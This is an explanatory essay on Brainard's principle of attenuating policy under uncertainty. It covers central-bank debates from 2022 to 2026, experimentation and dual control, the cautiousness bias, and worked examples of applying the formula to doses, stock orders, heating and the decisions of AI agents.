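In August 2022, with inflation high on both sides of the Atlantic, Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank argued against caution in *Monetary Policy and the Great Volatility*, her speech at the Jackson Hole conference (Schnabel 2022). She described a choice between a path of caution and a path of "determination", which accepts lower growth and higher unemployment to bring inflation down. She called the second path the robust-control approach. She also said that Brainard's principle does not hold at the lower bound or when the persistence of inflation is uncertain.

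Schnabel gave three reasons for determination: inflation might last longer than forecasters expected, the public might lose confidence in the inflation target, and acting too late could do great economic damage. On the third point, she argued that interest rates have less effect than they did in the 1980s. Companies are less sensitive to the cost of credit because they invest more in intangible assets such as software, which are hard to borrow against. In the euro area, these assets' share of investment rose from about 12 per cent in 1995 to 23 per cent. Inflation also responds less to a weak domestic economy than it used to, so bringing it down once it is entrenched could require a deep recession.

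Attenuation can still be the best policy when persistence is uncertain, because uncertainty about the effect of interest rates can outweigh uncertainty about persistence, so "breaks down" is too strong. A weaker instrument also justifies only a moderate increase in its use. If the doctor's drug lowered blood pressure by 1.5 points per milligram instead of 2, with the same standard deviation of 1, the plug-in dose would rise by a third, from 5 milligrams to 6.67. The best dose would rise only from 4 to 4.62, because the relative uncertainty would also be higher.

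Despite the label, Schnabel's case depends more on the unequal harm from different errors than on worst-case planning. She cites economist Carl Walsh's advice that central banks should assume inflation is persistent, because underestimating persistence does more harm than overestimating it. A central bank can accept this advice and still minimise an ordinary expected loss.

### Risk management in 2025 and 2026

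Central bankers now usually discuss these questions as *risk management*, which means weighing possible outcomes by how likely they are and how much damage they would do. In a background paper for the Federal Reserve's 2025 strategy review, Garga and colleagues advise that the most likely forecast is usually a good guide when risks are balanced, but not when bad outcomes are more likely or more damaging on one side. They minimise expected loss using subjective probabilities, and note that robust control can give answers that are sensitive to assumptions about the worst case.

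Risk management and attenuation can work together. Suppose the doctor thinks the gap is most likely 10 but sees a one-in-five chance that it is 20. The average gap is 12, so the plug-in dose is 6 milligrams and the attenuated dose is 4.8. The risk of a larger gap raises the attenuated dose from 4 milligrams to 4.8, which is still below the plug-in dose because the doctor is uncertain about the drug's effect.

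This kind of insurance can look like a mistake afterwards. In one simulation, Garga and colleagues gave policymakers a strong initial belief that a recession was coming, then let the economy follow its baseline path. The policymakers at first kept interest rates lower than they would have with perfect foresight. As they learned that no recession was coming, they had to raise rates above the path they would otherwise have followed.

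Williams, by then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, returned to the subject in a speech, *Uncertainty and Robust Monetary Policy* (2025). He calls a model of the economy *fault tolerant*, a term from engineering, if a policy that is wrong for it does little harm. He recommends leaning towards the policy that suits the least tolerant model, in case that model is right.

Brainard's formula already gives more weight to the patient for whom dosing errors do more harm. The ideal dose is 10 milligrams for the resistant patient and 3.33 for the sensitive one. A dose 1 milligram away from the ideal adds 1 point of squared loss for the resistant patient and 9 for the sensitive one. Averaging the two ideal doses with weights of 1 and 9 gives 4 milligrams, the same dose as the formula. But planning for the least tolerant model can also mean acting more. Williams thinks central banks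 should respond more strongly to inflation when people's long-run expectations might drift away from the target.

Assigning the probabilities is harder than using them. In *Accounting for Uncertainty and Risks in Monetary Policy*, Bauer, Berge and colleagues (2025) report that major central banks still communicate risks mainly in words. Many also publish scenarios, such as a recession or an oil shock, without stating how likely each is. In *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026) try to connect such scenarios with statistical forecasts, which have probabilities but are hard to interpret economically. They treat each scenario as a forecast distribution that applies under certain conditions.

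Even well-measured risks may not all favour the same action. Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Jefferson Sees Risks to Both Inflation, Jobs Goals* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Federal Reserve vice chair Philip Jefferson saw a risk of lower employment, which calls for lower interest rates, and a risk of higher inflation, which calls for higher ones. By November 2026, according to EconoTimes, he was describing the labour market as broadly solid and wanted the direction of inflation to count for more in future decisions.

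### What remains of the defence of moderation

The arguments for forceful action rest on a larger gap, greater harm from a shortfall or greater harm from leaving a deviation in place. None of these removes the variance that a larger action adds. A doctor who faces a gap of 12 and counts shortfalls twice as heavily as overshoots should prescribe 5.45 milligrams. That is more than the 5 milligrams that would close a gap of 10 on average, but less than the 6 milligrams that would close a gap of 12.

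In 2013, Williams defended a strong response, moderated somewhat because of uncertainty. His argument does not hold when shortfalls are far more harmful than overshoots, as they may be in a financial crisis.

The Federal Reserve does seem to hold back when it is less sure. Ferrara (2025), in *Cautious Monetary Policy*, finds that when economic forecasts are less precise, the Fed changes interest rates less in response to a given change in inflation or economic activity, and sudden changes in demand cause larger swings in inflation and unemployment. These findings need not mean that the caution is a mistake, because Ferrara explains both with a model in which the central bank makes the best use of poor information. The bank sees only a noisy signal of the change in demand, so it attributes part of it to noise and responds to a smaller estimated gap. The explanation does not use Brainard's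 formula, because the bank in the model knows exactly how strongly its actions work.

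## Acting in order to learn the effect

A decision-maker who holds back for lack of information can sometimes learn more by acting. If a patient's response to a drug is unknown but doesn't change over time, the doctor learns something about it from each dose.

Suppose the patient responds at a rate of either 1 or 3 points per milligram, with equal probability, and that outside events shift each reading by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 points. After a dose of 1 milligram, the expected readings in the two cases are 2 points apart, or half a standard deviation. After 4 milligrams, they are 8 points apart, or two standard deviations. A doctor who guessed the rate from one reading would be wrong about 40 per cent of the time after the smaller dose and about 16 per cent after the larger one.

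If the dose is *a* milligrams, dividing the observed change by *a* estimates the response with a standard error of 4/*a*. The doctor would therefore need sixteen readings at 1 milligram to match the precision of one reading at 4 milligrams. Attenuation slows learning for the same reason. An agent that takes 80 per cent of the plug-in action gets 64 per cent as much information from each result as it would from the full action, and one that takes 20 per cent gets only 4 per cent.

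*Probing* means acting partly to learn how strongly one's actions work. Engineers call the wider problem *dual control*, because each action both changes the outcome and affects what the agent will know later.

### Caution now or knowledge later

Suppose the drug wears off each month, so the doctor faces a new gap of 10 every month. With only one month, the best dose is 4 milligrams and the expected loss is 20. (The noise in the readings adds the same amount to the loss every month, so these figures leave it out.) With two months, the doctor can learn from the first reading before choosing the second dose. If the first dose is 4 milligrams, this learning lowers the expected loss in the second month from 20 to 11.8.

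A slightly larger first dose, 4.3 milligrams, is best over the two months together. But it lowers the total only from 31.8 to 31.2, because the dose that is best for the first month alone already gives the doctor most of the information.

Probing is worth more when the doctor will use what they learn for longer. Suppose the doctor can change the dose only once, after the first month, and then has to keep it for eleven months.

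| First dose (mg) | Loss in first month | Loss in each later month | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 19.5 | 280 |
| 4 | 20 | 11.8 | 149 |
| 5 | 25 | 8.5 | 118 |
| 6.4 | 49 | 4.7 | 101 |

The best first dose is now 6.4 milligrams, above the plug-in dose of 5. The doctor accepts a worse first month to choose a better dose for the rest of the year.

Prescott (1972), in *The Multi-Period Control Problem Under Uncertainty*, studied this trade-off for an outcome that depends on the action through a single unknown slope. Experimentation was important when the slope was very uncertain. Otherwise, according to a summary by the economist Volker Wieland, the best policy differed little from one that ignored future learning.

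Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, compared several rules in a two-step problem with an unknown effect strength, averaging 10,000 simulations for each. In their first case, where the relative uncertainty was 1.4, the plug-in rule gave a first action of 2.53, and a cautious rule that ignored future learning gave 1.71. The best first action was slightly smaller, at 1.63, probably because an agent that expects to know more at the second step can leave more of the correction until then. It gave an average loss of 17.23, barely below the cautious rule's 17.24.

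Probing mattered more when the loss didn't include early misses. In a case where the loss included only the final outcome and a penalty for acting, the best first action was 0.85, compared with 0.34 under the plug-in rule and 0.49 under the cautious rule.

### When caution perpetuates itself

An agent that is very unsure of its effect takes a small action, learns little from it, and so has reason to take another small action. If the estimated effect is zero, Brainard's formula sets the action to zero, and the agent gets no evidence that could change the estimate.

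Bar-Shalom and Tse included a case in which the agent expected its action to have no effect on average. The plug-in rule, the cautious rule and two more sophisticated rules all did nothing at the first step, which gave an expected loss of 24.1. The best policy took an action of 1.67. This reduced the expected loss by 27 per cent, because the agent learned from the action and could use that information at the second step.

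An agent can also get stuck while acting. Wieland's *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation* describes an agent that doesn't know what the outcome would be without action or how much each unit of action changes it. In the simplest version, the outcome of an action x is either 4 − x or x − 1, plus noise, and the target is zero, so the right action is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. An agent that considers both cases equally likely, and wants only the best immediate result, chooses 2.5. The expected outcome is then 1.5 in both cases, so the agent can't learn from the results which case is true.

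Choosing 4 instead would double the expected squared miss for one step, from 2.25 to 4.5. But the expected outcomes would then be 0 and 3, which are three standard deviations apart. (With only two possible relationships, this trap cannot occur if both slopes have the same sign.)

Wieland then let the starting level and the slope take any value and simulated 1,000 runs. One agent updated its estimates but never experimented. After 20 steps, its action was still more than 1 unit from the correct value of 4 in 11 per cent of runs. This happened in 0.8 per cent of runs for an agent that experimented optimally and gave each step 95 per cent of the weight of the one before. Experimentation lowered the average loss by 31 per cent.

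The gain is larger than in Prescott's problem because the agent does not know what would happen if it did nothing. If it repeats the same action, it learns the result of that action but not how a different action would change the result.

Successful control can also hide an effect. Vansteenberghe points out that the measured response of inflation to economic slack becomes weaker as central banks get better at stabilising inflation. An observer could think the relationship is weak when the policy is in fact working.

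These models assume that the unknown relationship stays the same. Wieland (1999), in *Learning and Control*, lets it change over time and finds that the best decisions still involve some experimentation. As the relationship changes, existing knowledge goes out of date, so each experiment is worth less but the agent has more to learn. The best policy is hard to compute. Kendrick (2015) uses the model from Wieland's 2002 paper with Günter Beck, a successor to the 1999 paper, as a benchmark for an approximate method.

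### What a central bank would gain from experiments

*Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (Cogley, Colacito and Sargent, 2005) estimated how much a government with two theories of unemployment would gain from experimenting. In the first theory, associated with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, each point of planned quarterly inflation lowers unemployment by about 0.28 points. In the second, associated with Robert Lucas, planned inflation has no effect on unemployment. Both theories fitted American data from 1948 to 1963 about equally well.

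They compared a government that experiments on purpose with one that learns from results but ignores future learning when it chooses its policy. The two governments' expected losses were too close to tell apart on a graph. Deliberate experimentation shortened the median time to identify the true theory by about 10 per cent, or two years. For example, a government that began with equal confidence in both theories needed 39 quarters instead of 45 when the first theory was true.

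The published version, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2007), explains that random shocks were large enough to provide plenty of accidental experiments. The gain from deliberate experiments rose when the government gave more weight to keeping inflation low, because such a government varies inflation less through its ordinary policy and so learns less by accident. When the weight became extremely large, the gain fell again, because even the experimenting government kept inflation very low.

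Caution perpetuates itself here too. When the government is 99 per cent sure of the wrong theory and does not experiment, the time it takes to discover its mistake depends on which theory it believes. If it wrongly believes that inflation affects unemployment, it keeps using inflation and discovers its mistake after a median of 107 quarters. If it wrongly believes that inflation has no effect, it keeps planned inflation near zero and the median rises to 267 quarters, or about 67 years.

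Central bankers have objected to experiments even where experimenting is optimal in theory. Cogley and colleagues quote Alan Blinder's view that you don't experiment on a real economy "solely to sharpen your econometric estimates". Lucas thought large social experiments were "best admired at a distance", since other people are harmed if the theory behind them is wrong.

Cogley and colleagues suggest some reasons for this reluctance. The true model may not be among those the policymaker is considering, in which case an experiment designed to choose between them may teach little. Good experiments are also hard to design, and a bad one can be worse than none. The results of Bar-Shalom and Tse support the second point. Their approximate probing rule performed worse than the cautious rule in six of seven cases, usually by a small amount. It did much better in the seventh, where the estimated effect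 was zero.

Svensson and Williams (2008) found that learning did not always help in a model where the public also forms expectations. This result is partly due to their assumption that the public and the policymaker have the same information.

I think the case against experimenting on a whole economy is strong because the estimated gains are so small. That case is weaker for an agent that can try an action on one shop or customer and undo it the next day.

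### Small trials before full actions

A doctor who prescribes 4 milligrams every month for a year has an expected loss of 240. If the readings contained no noise, the doctor could learn the patient's response exactly from one month at 1 milligram. There would then be no reason to attenuate, and the doctor could prescribe the full 10 milligrams to a resistant patient or 3.3 to a sensitive one. The expected loss for the year would be 65, all of it from the trial month.

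At the earlier noise level, the same trial is a mistake. It raises the first month's loss by 45 compared with a dose of 4 milligrams, but lowers the loss in each later month by only about half a point. The total loss is 280, which is worse than never adjusting the dose. The doctor would do better to start at 4 milligrams or more and adjust from there.

Delay can also make a trial not worth running. If a noiseless trial takes three months to give a result, the doctor loses 195 while waiting, which is still less than 240. If it takes four months, the doctor loses 260, which is more than 240.

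A small trial followed by a full action therefore works best when the trial's result is clear and arrives well before the full action is due. It also helps if misses during the trial matter little. They matter little to the shop with stock to clear by the end of the month, which can test an advert in the first week because only the final stock counts. An agent can reduce the noise by running the same trial in many places at once, if the effect is the same in all of them. But the trial may need to be very large. The advertising experiments that Lewis and Rao analysed left wide margins of error even with millions of customers.

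The trial has to be reversible, or the agent may be unable to correct an unexpectedly strong effect. It also has to be informative about the full action. For example, testing a drug at 1 milligram can't show whether it stops working or becomes toxic at 10.

### Plug-in control over long horizons

Finding the best experiment takes a lot of computation. One of Wieland's policies took 15 days to compute on a 1990s workstation. A much simpler method does almost as well over a long enough run. The agent takes the plug-in action plus a little random noise, and re-estimates the effects as data arrive.

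In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) studied repeated control with fixed but unknown persistence and effect strength. They proved that once the estimates are accurate enough, the extra loss from plug-in control is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error. For an earlier method that guards against errors, the proven bound is proportional to the error itself, so it is larger when errors are small. But that method tolerates much larger errors, and Mania and colleagues conclude that guarding against them is important when uncertainty is moderate.

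Ignoring constants, adding noise with variance s to the actions increases the loss by s at each step, or Ts over T steps. The resulting estimates have a squared error of about 1/(sT), which adds 1/s to the loss over the same T steps. The total extra loss, Ts + 1/s, is smallest when s = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. A run that is 100 times longer therefore has only 10 times the total extra loss, or a tenth as much per step. In practice, the agent starts with more noise and reduces it over time.

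Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no method can in general make regret grow more slowly than √T, however cleverly it experiments. An agent that always follows the same rule cannot learn everything it needs. Suppose it always counters the current deviation with an action 0.4 times as large. If persistence is 1 and the effect strength is 2, a fifth of the deviation remains on average after each step. The same is true if persistence is 1.4 and the effect strength is 3. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to depart from its rule, which worsens its control if the rule was good.

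Despite these results, caution may still be necessary at the start. Simchowitz and Foster's method needs an initial rule that already keeps the system stable, and a first phase in which the agent collects data before relying on its own estimates. The loss from early errors can also be very large, although it hardly grows with T and so becomes a negligible part of the total over a long enough run.

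The proof also requires accurate estimates. Suppose that, under the best rule, each unit of squared deviation leads to a total loss of 2. The simplest version of the guarantee then applies only if the estimates are within 1/1,728 of the true values. Real systems probably tolerate much larger errors, but the theorem does not establish how much larger.

In Gravell and Summers's simulations, allowing for uncertainty also helped most in the early steps. Wieland reports that in simulations from the 1970s, plug-in rules produced much larger early swings than rules that allowed for uncertainty. A controller that starts from a safe rule and makes thousands of small adjustments can accept some early errors in return for better control later. But a doctor with twelve appointments may have too few for later gains to make up for early errors, and a large enough error could kill the patient.

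## When others anticipate the restraint

Firms that expect higher prices raise their own, so a central bank known for restraint may have more inflation to fight than one known for force. A doctor known for prescribing small doses does not have this problem, because that reputation does not raise a patient's blood pressure.

Dupraz and colleagues object to attenuation for this reason. They accept Brainard's calculation for any given set of expectations, but argue that expectations change if people know the bank will do less. The bank then ends up acting as strongly as it had hoped not to, with inflation further from target. They call this the *cautiousness bias*.

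### How the gap grows

Suppose a central bank measures inflation in tenths of a percentage point. Each unit of action, a rise in the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation, lowers inflation by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The bank cares only about inflation. Events then unfold in this order:

1. Firms learn that a coming shock will push inflation 10 above target. Some of them set their prices now, using the inflation they expect.
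2. The shock arrives. The bank observes it and knows what inflation firms expect.
3. The bank chooses its action.
4. The action takes effect, more or less strongly than the bank estimated, and inflation settles.

In the simplest version of the model, every tenth of a point of inflation that firms expect above target adds a tenth of a point to actual inflation. If firms expect an excess of e, the bank faces a gap of 10 + e. With a relative uncertainty of one half, the bank takes 80 per cent of the plug-in action and leaves 20 per cent of the gap open on average.

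| Excess inflation firms expect | Gap | Attenuated action | Average excess inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 2.4 | 12.4 | 4.96 | 2.48 |
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

If firms expected inflation to be on target, the bank would leave it 2 above target, so firms that understand the bank would not expect that. If they expected it to be 2 above target, it would end up 2.4 above. Their expectation matches the outcome only when they expect 2.5. The bank then takes an action of 5, which would have closed the original gap of 10 on average, but inflation is still 2.5 above target.

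The bank cannot avoid this by being more cautious. If firms forecast correctly on average, then e = 10 + e − 2a. The e cancels, so a = 5 whatever firms expect. Caution therefore changes how far inflation ends up from target but not the size of the action. If everyone knew that the bank would do nothing, firms could not forecast correctly, because inflation would always be 10 higher than they expected.

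### Choosing case by case or committing in advance

The bank would do better if firms believed that it would always respond at full strength. They would then expect inflation to be on target, and an action of 5 would have an expected loss of 25, all of it from uncertainty about the action's effect, compared with 31.25 when firms foresee restraint.

But the bank would want to break its promise. Once firms had set their prices expecting inflation to be on target, the bank would face a gap of 10, and an action of 4 would lower its loss from 25 to 20. Firms can work this out in advance, so they do not believe the promise.

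Economists call choosing afresh each time *discretion*, and binding oneself in advance *commitment*. Under discretion, the bank treats firms' expectations as fixed because firms have already formed them. Each choice is the best one available at that moment, but firms form their expectations by predicting those choices. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the same kind of problem in 1977 for a central bank that wants to push output above its normal level, but the cautiousness bias can arise without that aim.

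A committed bank should still scale down its response to anything firms did not foresee, because their prices cannot already reflect it. Suppose firms foresaw 6 of the 10 points and the other 4 were a surprise. A committed bank would take an action of 3 for the foreseen part and 1.6 for the surprise, a total of 4.6, leaving inflation 0.8 above target on average. A bank acting case by case would take the same total action but leave inflation 2.3 above target.

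### How large the bias is

When others anticipate the restraint, the average miss is the original gap times the square of the relative uncertainty, so a small uncertainty again has little effect. The next table gives expected losses for an original gap of 10.

| Relative uncertainty | Unforeseen restraint | Full strength, as expected | Foreseen restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.9 | 6.25 | 6.6 |
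| 0.5 | 20 | 25 | 31.25 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

When others anticipate an agent's restraint, it raises the loss relative to acting at full strength, by the same factor that unanticipated restraint would lower it. At a relative uncertainty of 1, anticipated restraint doubles the loss.

These figures assume that firms know both the bank's rule and the true effect of interest rates, which the bank itself does not know. Most firms probably pay far less attention. Dupraz and colleagues study a version in which only 25 per cent of firms update their information each quarter, the bank attenuates by 25 per cent, and the shock fades slowly. At first, long-term interest rates (after subtracting expected inflation) move 75 per cent as far as they would without caution. Their equations imply that the bank can hold back only temporarily, because that figure rises to about 85 per cent after a year and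 92 per cent after two.

In another version, firms look ahead to next quarter's inflation, so the bias appears immediately and depends on how long the shock lasts. With an attenuation factor of 0.8 and firms that discount the next quarter by 1 per cent, the bank makes 80 per cent of the full response to a shock that lasts one quarter. If 95 per cent of the shock persists from each quarter to the next, the bank makes 99 per cent of the full response.

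Caution can even make nominal interest rates, which are not adjusted for expected inflation, move further. When a weak economy lowers expected inflation, the central bank has to cut its nominal rate by more to achieve the same stimulus. A cautious bank can therefore hit the lower bound on interest rates when a more forceful one would not.

In all these versions, inflation is still on target on average, because upward and downward shocks balance. This changes if the bank best understands the effects of an interest rate other than the normal one. Suppose it understands them best at one unit above normal, and so leans towards that level. Firms foresee this and expect lower inflation. Interest rates still average their normal level, but inflation averages 0.05 points below target.

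In *A pitfall of cautiousness*, Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver say that their model is too stylised to estimate the cost for an actual central bank.

Gradualism can have a related problem. Dupraz and colleagues describe a model by Jeremy Stein and Adi Sunderam in which a central bank moves slowly to avoid sudden jumps in long-term interest rates. Investors learn that a small move means more will follow, so long-term rates react more strongly to each one, which partly defeats the purpose of moving slowly.

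### A less cautious central banker

If the bank can't bind itself, the government can appoint someone who worries less about uncertainty than society does. The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed a similar remedy in 1985 for central banks that are tempted to create too much inflation. The drawback is that such a person also responds too strongly to surprises, when attenuation would have been right.

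The best banker to appoint depends on how many shocks people foresee. In the running example, if people foresee half the shocks and the shocks are all the same size, the formulas of Dupraz and colleagues give a best attenuation factor of about 0.90. The average loss is then 23.7, compared with 25.6 for a banker who uses society's own factor of 0.80 and 25 for one who ignores uncertainty. Ignoring uncertainty completely is best only if people foresee every shock.

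In slides from 2023, Dupraz and colleagues call uncertainty about the instrument "a genuine problem" and see no easy way to calibrate the response. They also suggest tools that reduce the uncertainty, such as the European Central Bank's Transmission Protection Instrument, a bond-buying programme meant to help changes in its interest rate reach all euro-area countries. Where such tools are available, they seem a better remedy, because they lower the loss whether or not anyone foresees the restraint.

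### Missing the announced target

A central bank that regularly falls short of its announced target may lose credibility. Demertzis and Viegi (2009), in *Aiming for the Bull's Eye*, study a bank that starts with zero inflation and announces a target of 2 per cent. Workers agree wages based on the inflation they expect. The bank wants to hit its target and to avoid surprising workers, because surprises push output away from its normal level.

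Suppose the relative uncertainty is again one half. If workers expected 2 per cent inflation, a cautious bank would deliver 1.6 per cent on average. If they then expected 1.6 per cent, the bank would aim for 1.8, halfway between their expectation and its 2 per cent target, and deliver 1.44. As this repeats, inflation settles at an average of 1.33 per cent. In 100,000 simulations, average inflation under the cautious rule was 1.34 per cent.

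Demertzis and Viegi propose that the bank aim past its target, by an amount that grows with uncertainty. Here it would aim for 3 per cent on average to deliver 2. The result is the same as under the plug-in rule, and simulated inflation averaged 2.00 per cent.

The cautious bank falls short on average because inflation starts below target. If inflation were already at 2 per cent and shocks were balanced, the cautious bank would also hit its target on average. The argument therefore applies better to a central bank trying to move inflation to a new level than to one holding it steady.

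The forceful rule hits the target on average, but inflation varies more under it, so it is not necessarily better. Demertzis and Viegi therefore add a penalty for lost credibility, equal to the distance between expected inflation and the target.

| Relative uncertainty | Cautious rule | Forceful rule | Cautious rule with penalty | Forceful rule with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
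| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 4.98 | 2.50 | 5.00 |

With the penalty, the forceful rule has the lower average loss only at the smallest uncertainty, where attenuation is slight. At a relative uncertainty of one half, the two rules have almost equal average losses. The forceful rule has the smaller loss in 73 per cent of simulations at that level, but its bad outcomes are worse. The uncertainty at which the average losses are equal depends on the size of the penalty, which is assumed rather than estimated.

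### Forceful mistakes also cost credibility

The penalty includes only the misses that people expect in advance. The public may also judge a central bank by its results, and forceful policy can fail conspicuously. In the simulations with a relative uncertainty of one half, inflation had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points under the cautious rule and 1.12 under the forceful one. Average inflation was lower under the cautious rule, but its mean squared distance from the target, which takes this into account, was still smaller, at 1.08 compared with 1.25. Someone who judged the two banks by that record would trust the cautious one slightly more.

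Forceful policy can also miss predictably when the bank's estimate is wrong. In the earlier example, the bank faces a gap of 10 and believes that each unit of action lowers inflation by 2. Suppose the true figure is 3 and firms know it. They expect the bank to overdo it, so they raise prices less. Inflation then settles 3.3 below target under the plug-in rule, but only 1.7 below under the attenuated rule.

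But if the true effect is 1, inflation settles 10 above target under the plug-in rule and 15 above under the attenuated one. Restraint protects credibility when interest rates have a stronger effect than the bank thinks, and damages it when their effect is weaker. I don't think the credibility argument favors either side without evidence about which error is more likely.

### The argument in 2026

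Central bankers were still debating this in 2026. In May, Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India, cited Brainard's principle to defend a cautious response to a global energy shock, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Hasn’t Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Soumya Kanti Ghosh, an economist at the State Bank of India, had pointed to the work on the cautiousness bias.

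Malhotra (2026), in *Monetary Policy in a Time of Heightened Uncertainty*, also advised central banks to "avoid making firm commitments on the future path of policy". A bank can follow this advice and still remedy the cautiousness bias, because the remedy is a commitment to respond fully to foreseen shocks, which does not require announcing future interest rates. Malhotra did state that his restraint would end if inflation had spread through the economy. If people believe he will act on that condition, they have less reason to expect continued inaction.

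Much of the uncertainty in his case was about how long the energy shock would last, and Brainard's formula gives no reason to attenuate for that.

### When the objection applies

The objection applies only when other parties foresee the restraint and respond in ways that widen the gap. Brainard's formula is unchanged if nobody foresees the restraint, or if those who do cannot affect the outcome. A doctor treating blood pressure or an AI agent controlling a room's heating can usually ignore the objection, but an agent that negotiates prices may not be able to.

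Whether foreseen restraint helps also depends on how others react to it. Suppose everyone knows that a central bank is tempted to create inflation to raise output. If the bank acts on this temptation less because it is unsure how strongly its instrument works, people expect less inflation, and the restraint helps.

How strongly others react also matters. Suppose firms' expectations affect prices only partly, so each point of expected excess inflation adds half a point to the gap. In the running example, foreseen restraint then has an expected loss of 24.7, slightly less than the 25 from acting at full strength. The two losses are equal when each expected point adds about 0.53 points. Below that value, the bank does better with Brainard's full attenuation than with none, even if everyone expects it.

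## Which actions of AI agents the formula fits

In one afternoon, an AI agent working for a shop may order stock, email customers and move the sales records to a new database. Brainard's formula can help the agent decide how much stock to order, but it makes no sense to send 80 per cent of an email. The formula fits a task if:

- The agent can make the action smaller, and a smaller action has a proportionally smaller effect.
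- Doing nothing is neutral, so it neither causes harm nor adds uncertainty.
- Overshooting the target does harm, as well as falling short of it.
- The agent knows in which direction the action moves the outcome.
- The agent has an honest estimate of how much the effect strength varies.

An agent that is unsure of the direction of its effect can still use the formula if it knows the odds, but the result is harder to defend. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 3 points per milligram in five patients out of six and raises it by 3 points in the sixth. The mean effect is still a drop of 2 points per milligram, and the formula reduces the dose from 5 milligrams to 2.2. This dose has the lowest expected loss, but it raises blood pressure by 6.7 points in one patient out of six. Most doctors would want a test that identifies such patients first. An agent that doesn't know the odds can't make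 the calculation, and if it has several targets, the minimax argument for inaction may also apply.

The estimate of the standard deviation can be rough. The next table shows what happens when the agent misjudges it by a factor of two, for the usual gap of 10 and mean effect of 2.

| True standard deviation | Lowest expected loss | Loss if the agent assumes half the true figure | Loss if the agent assumes twice the true figure |
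|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22.5 | 31.25 |
| 2 | 50 | 68 | 68 |
| 4 | 80 | 125 | 90 |

Overestimating the spread does more damage than underestimating it when the effect is fairly well known, but less when the effect is very uncertain. Always assuming a large spread is therefore not a safe choice for an agent.

### Orders, budgets, doses and heating

Order quantities look like an ideal case, since an agent can order any number of boxes. But an order for 100 boxes of tinned tomatoes brings 100 boxes, so the effect strength is certain. The agent is unsure about demand, which is additive uncertainty and gives no reason to attenuate. (It may still want to order more or less than the expected demand, because a lost sale and an unsold box rarely cost the same.)

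Fresh fruit is different because some of it arrives spoiled. Suppose the shop needs 100 good boxes, and on average 80 per cent of the boxes it orders are good. The plug-in order is 125 boxes. If boxes in the same shipment tend to spoil together, so that the good share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the formula reduces the order to about 118.

If each box spoils independently instead, good and bad luck largely cancel out across the order. The variance grows in proportion to the size of the order, not to its square. The best order is only an eighth of a box below 125, so the agent can ignore the correction. The same applies when an agent contacts a thousand customers whose responses are unrelated. Attenuation should depend on the uncertainty they share, such as whether the offer appeals to anyone. An agent that used the spread of individual responses would hold back far too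 much.

The formula fits an advertising budget when the shop has a fixed stock to clear, because too many orders do harm, as well as too few. It fits less well when the owner has told the agent to make as much money as possible, because there is no target to overshoot. If sales equal the uncertain effect strength times some function of spending, average profit at any given budget depends only on the average effect strength, so uncertainty about the effect doesn't change the best budget. An owner who might go bankrupt has a different reason to spend less, which is that large losses would hurt more than equally large gains would help.

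Doses have been the running example because they meet the conditions well, but giving no dose is not always neutral. A patient who depends on insulin can die without it, so here too the agent should scale down only the change in dose.

Heating a room also fits the formula. An agent can supply a little more or less heat, people dislike rooms that are too hot or too cold, and more heating never cools the room. The agent can also keep learning how strong the effect is from thermometer readings. After a few cold mornings, it may know the effect well enough that attenuation hardly matters, though new windows would change the effect and make it uncertain again.

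### Uncertain side effects

An agent may know exactly how an action affects its target but not how it affects everything else. Suppose a meeting room is 10 degrees too cold, and each unit of heating warms it by exactly 1 degree. The office next door is already at the right temperature. Heat may leak through the wall and warm the office, or the boiler may send less hot water there and cool it. If each unit of heating changes the office by s degrees, an action a has a loss of

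(gap − a)² + w(sa)²

Here w is the weight on the office compared with the meeting room. Averaging over the possible side effects replaces s² with its mean. Setting the slope to zero gives −2(gap − a) + 2wa × (mean of s²) = 0, and so

a = gap / (1 + w × mean squared side effect)

If the weight is 1 and the side effect has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean squared side effect is 0.25. The agent should supply 10/1.25, or 8 units of heating, and leave the meeting room 2 degrees too cold. That is 80 per cent of the plug-in action, even though the main effect is certain. The expected loss falls from 25 to 20, as it did for the doctor.

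The mean squared side effect equals the square of the mean plus the variance. A known side effect of 0.5 degrees per unit would therefore reduce the action as much as this uncertain one does. The formula also treats any change in the office's temperature as harmful. If the people there simply preferred more warmth, the gains and losses would cancel on average, and the agent would have no reason to hold back for their sake.

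When the main effect is also uncertain, the denominator includes both kinds of uncertainty. If each unit of heating warms the meeting room by 1 degree on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best amount of heating falls to 10/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or about 6.7 units.

Further side effects add to the denominator. If the main effect is certain and there are four side effects like the one in the office, the agent should do only half the plug-in action. But the calculation includes only the side effects the agent has thought of, and an agent working in a large company's computer systems may miss many.

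### Actions that cannot be made smaller

For an action of fixed size A, the agent has to choose between all and nothing. Acting is better if

(g − μA)² + σ²A² < g²

This simplifies to A < 2μg/(μ² + σ²), which is twice the attenuated action. The doctor, whose attenuated dose is 4 milligrams, should give a tablet that can't be split if it contains less than 8 milligrams. Greater uncertainty lowers this limit, but it changes the decision from yes to no only when the limit falls below A.

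Even this rule assumes squared loss and an outcome on a single scale. Many of an agent's actions have neither.

An email to one customer is an example of an action that an agent cannot scale down. Softening the wording makes it a different message, and sending half of it may be worse than sending nothing.

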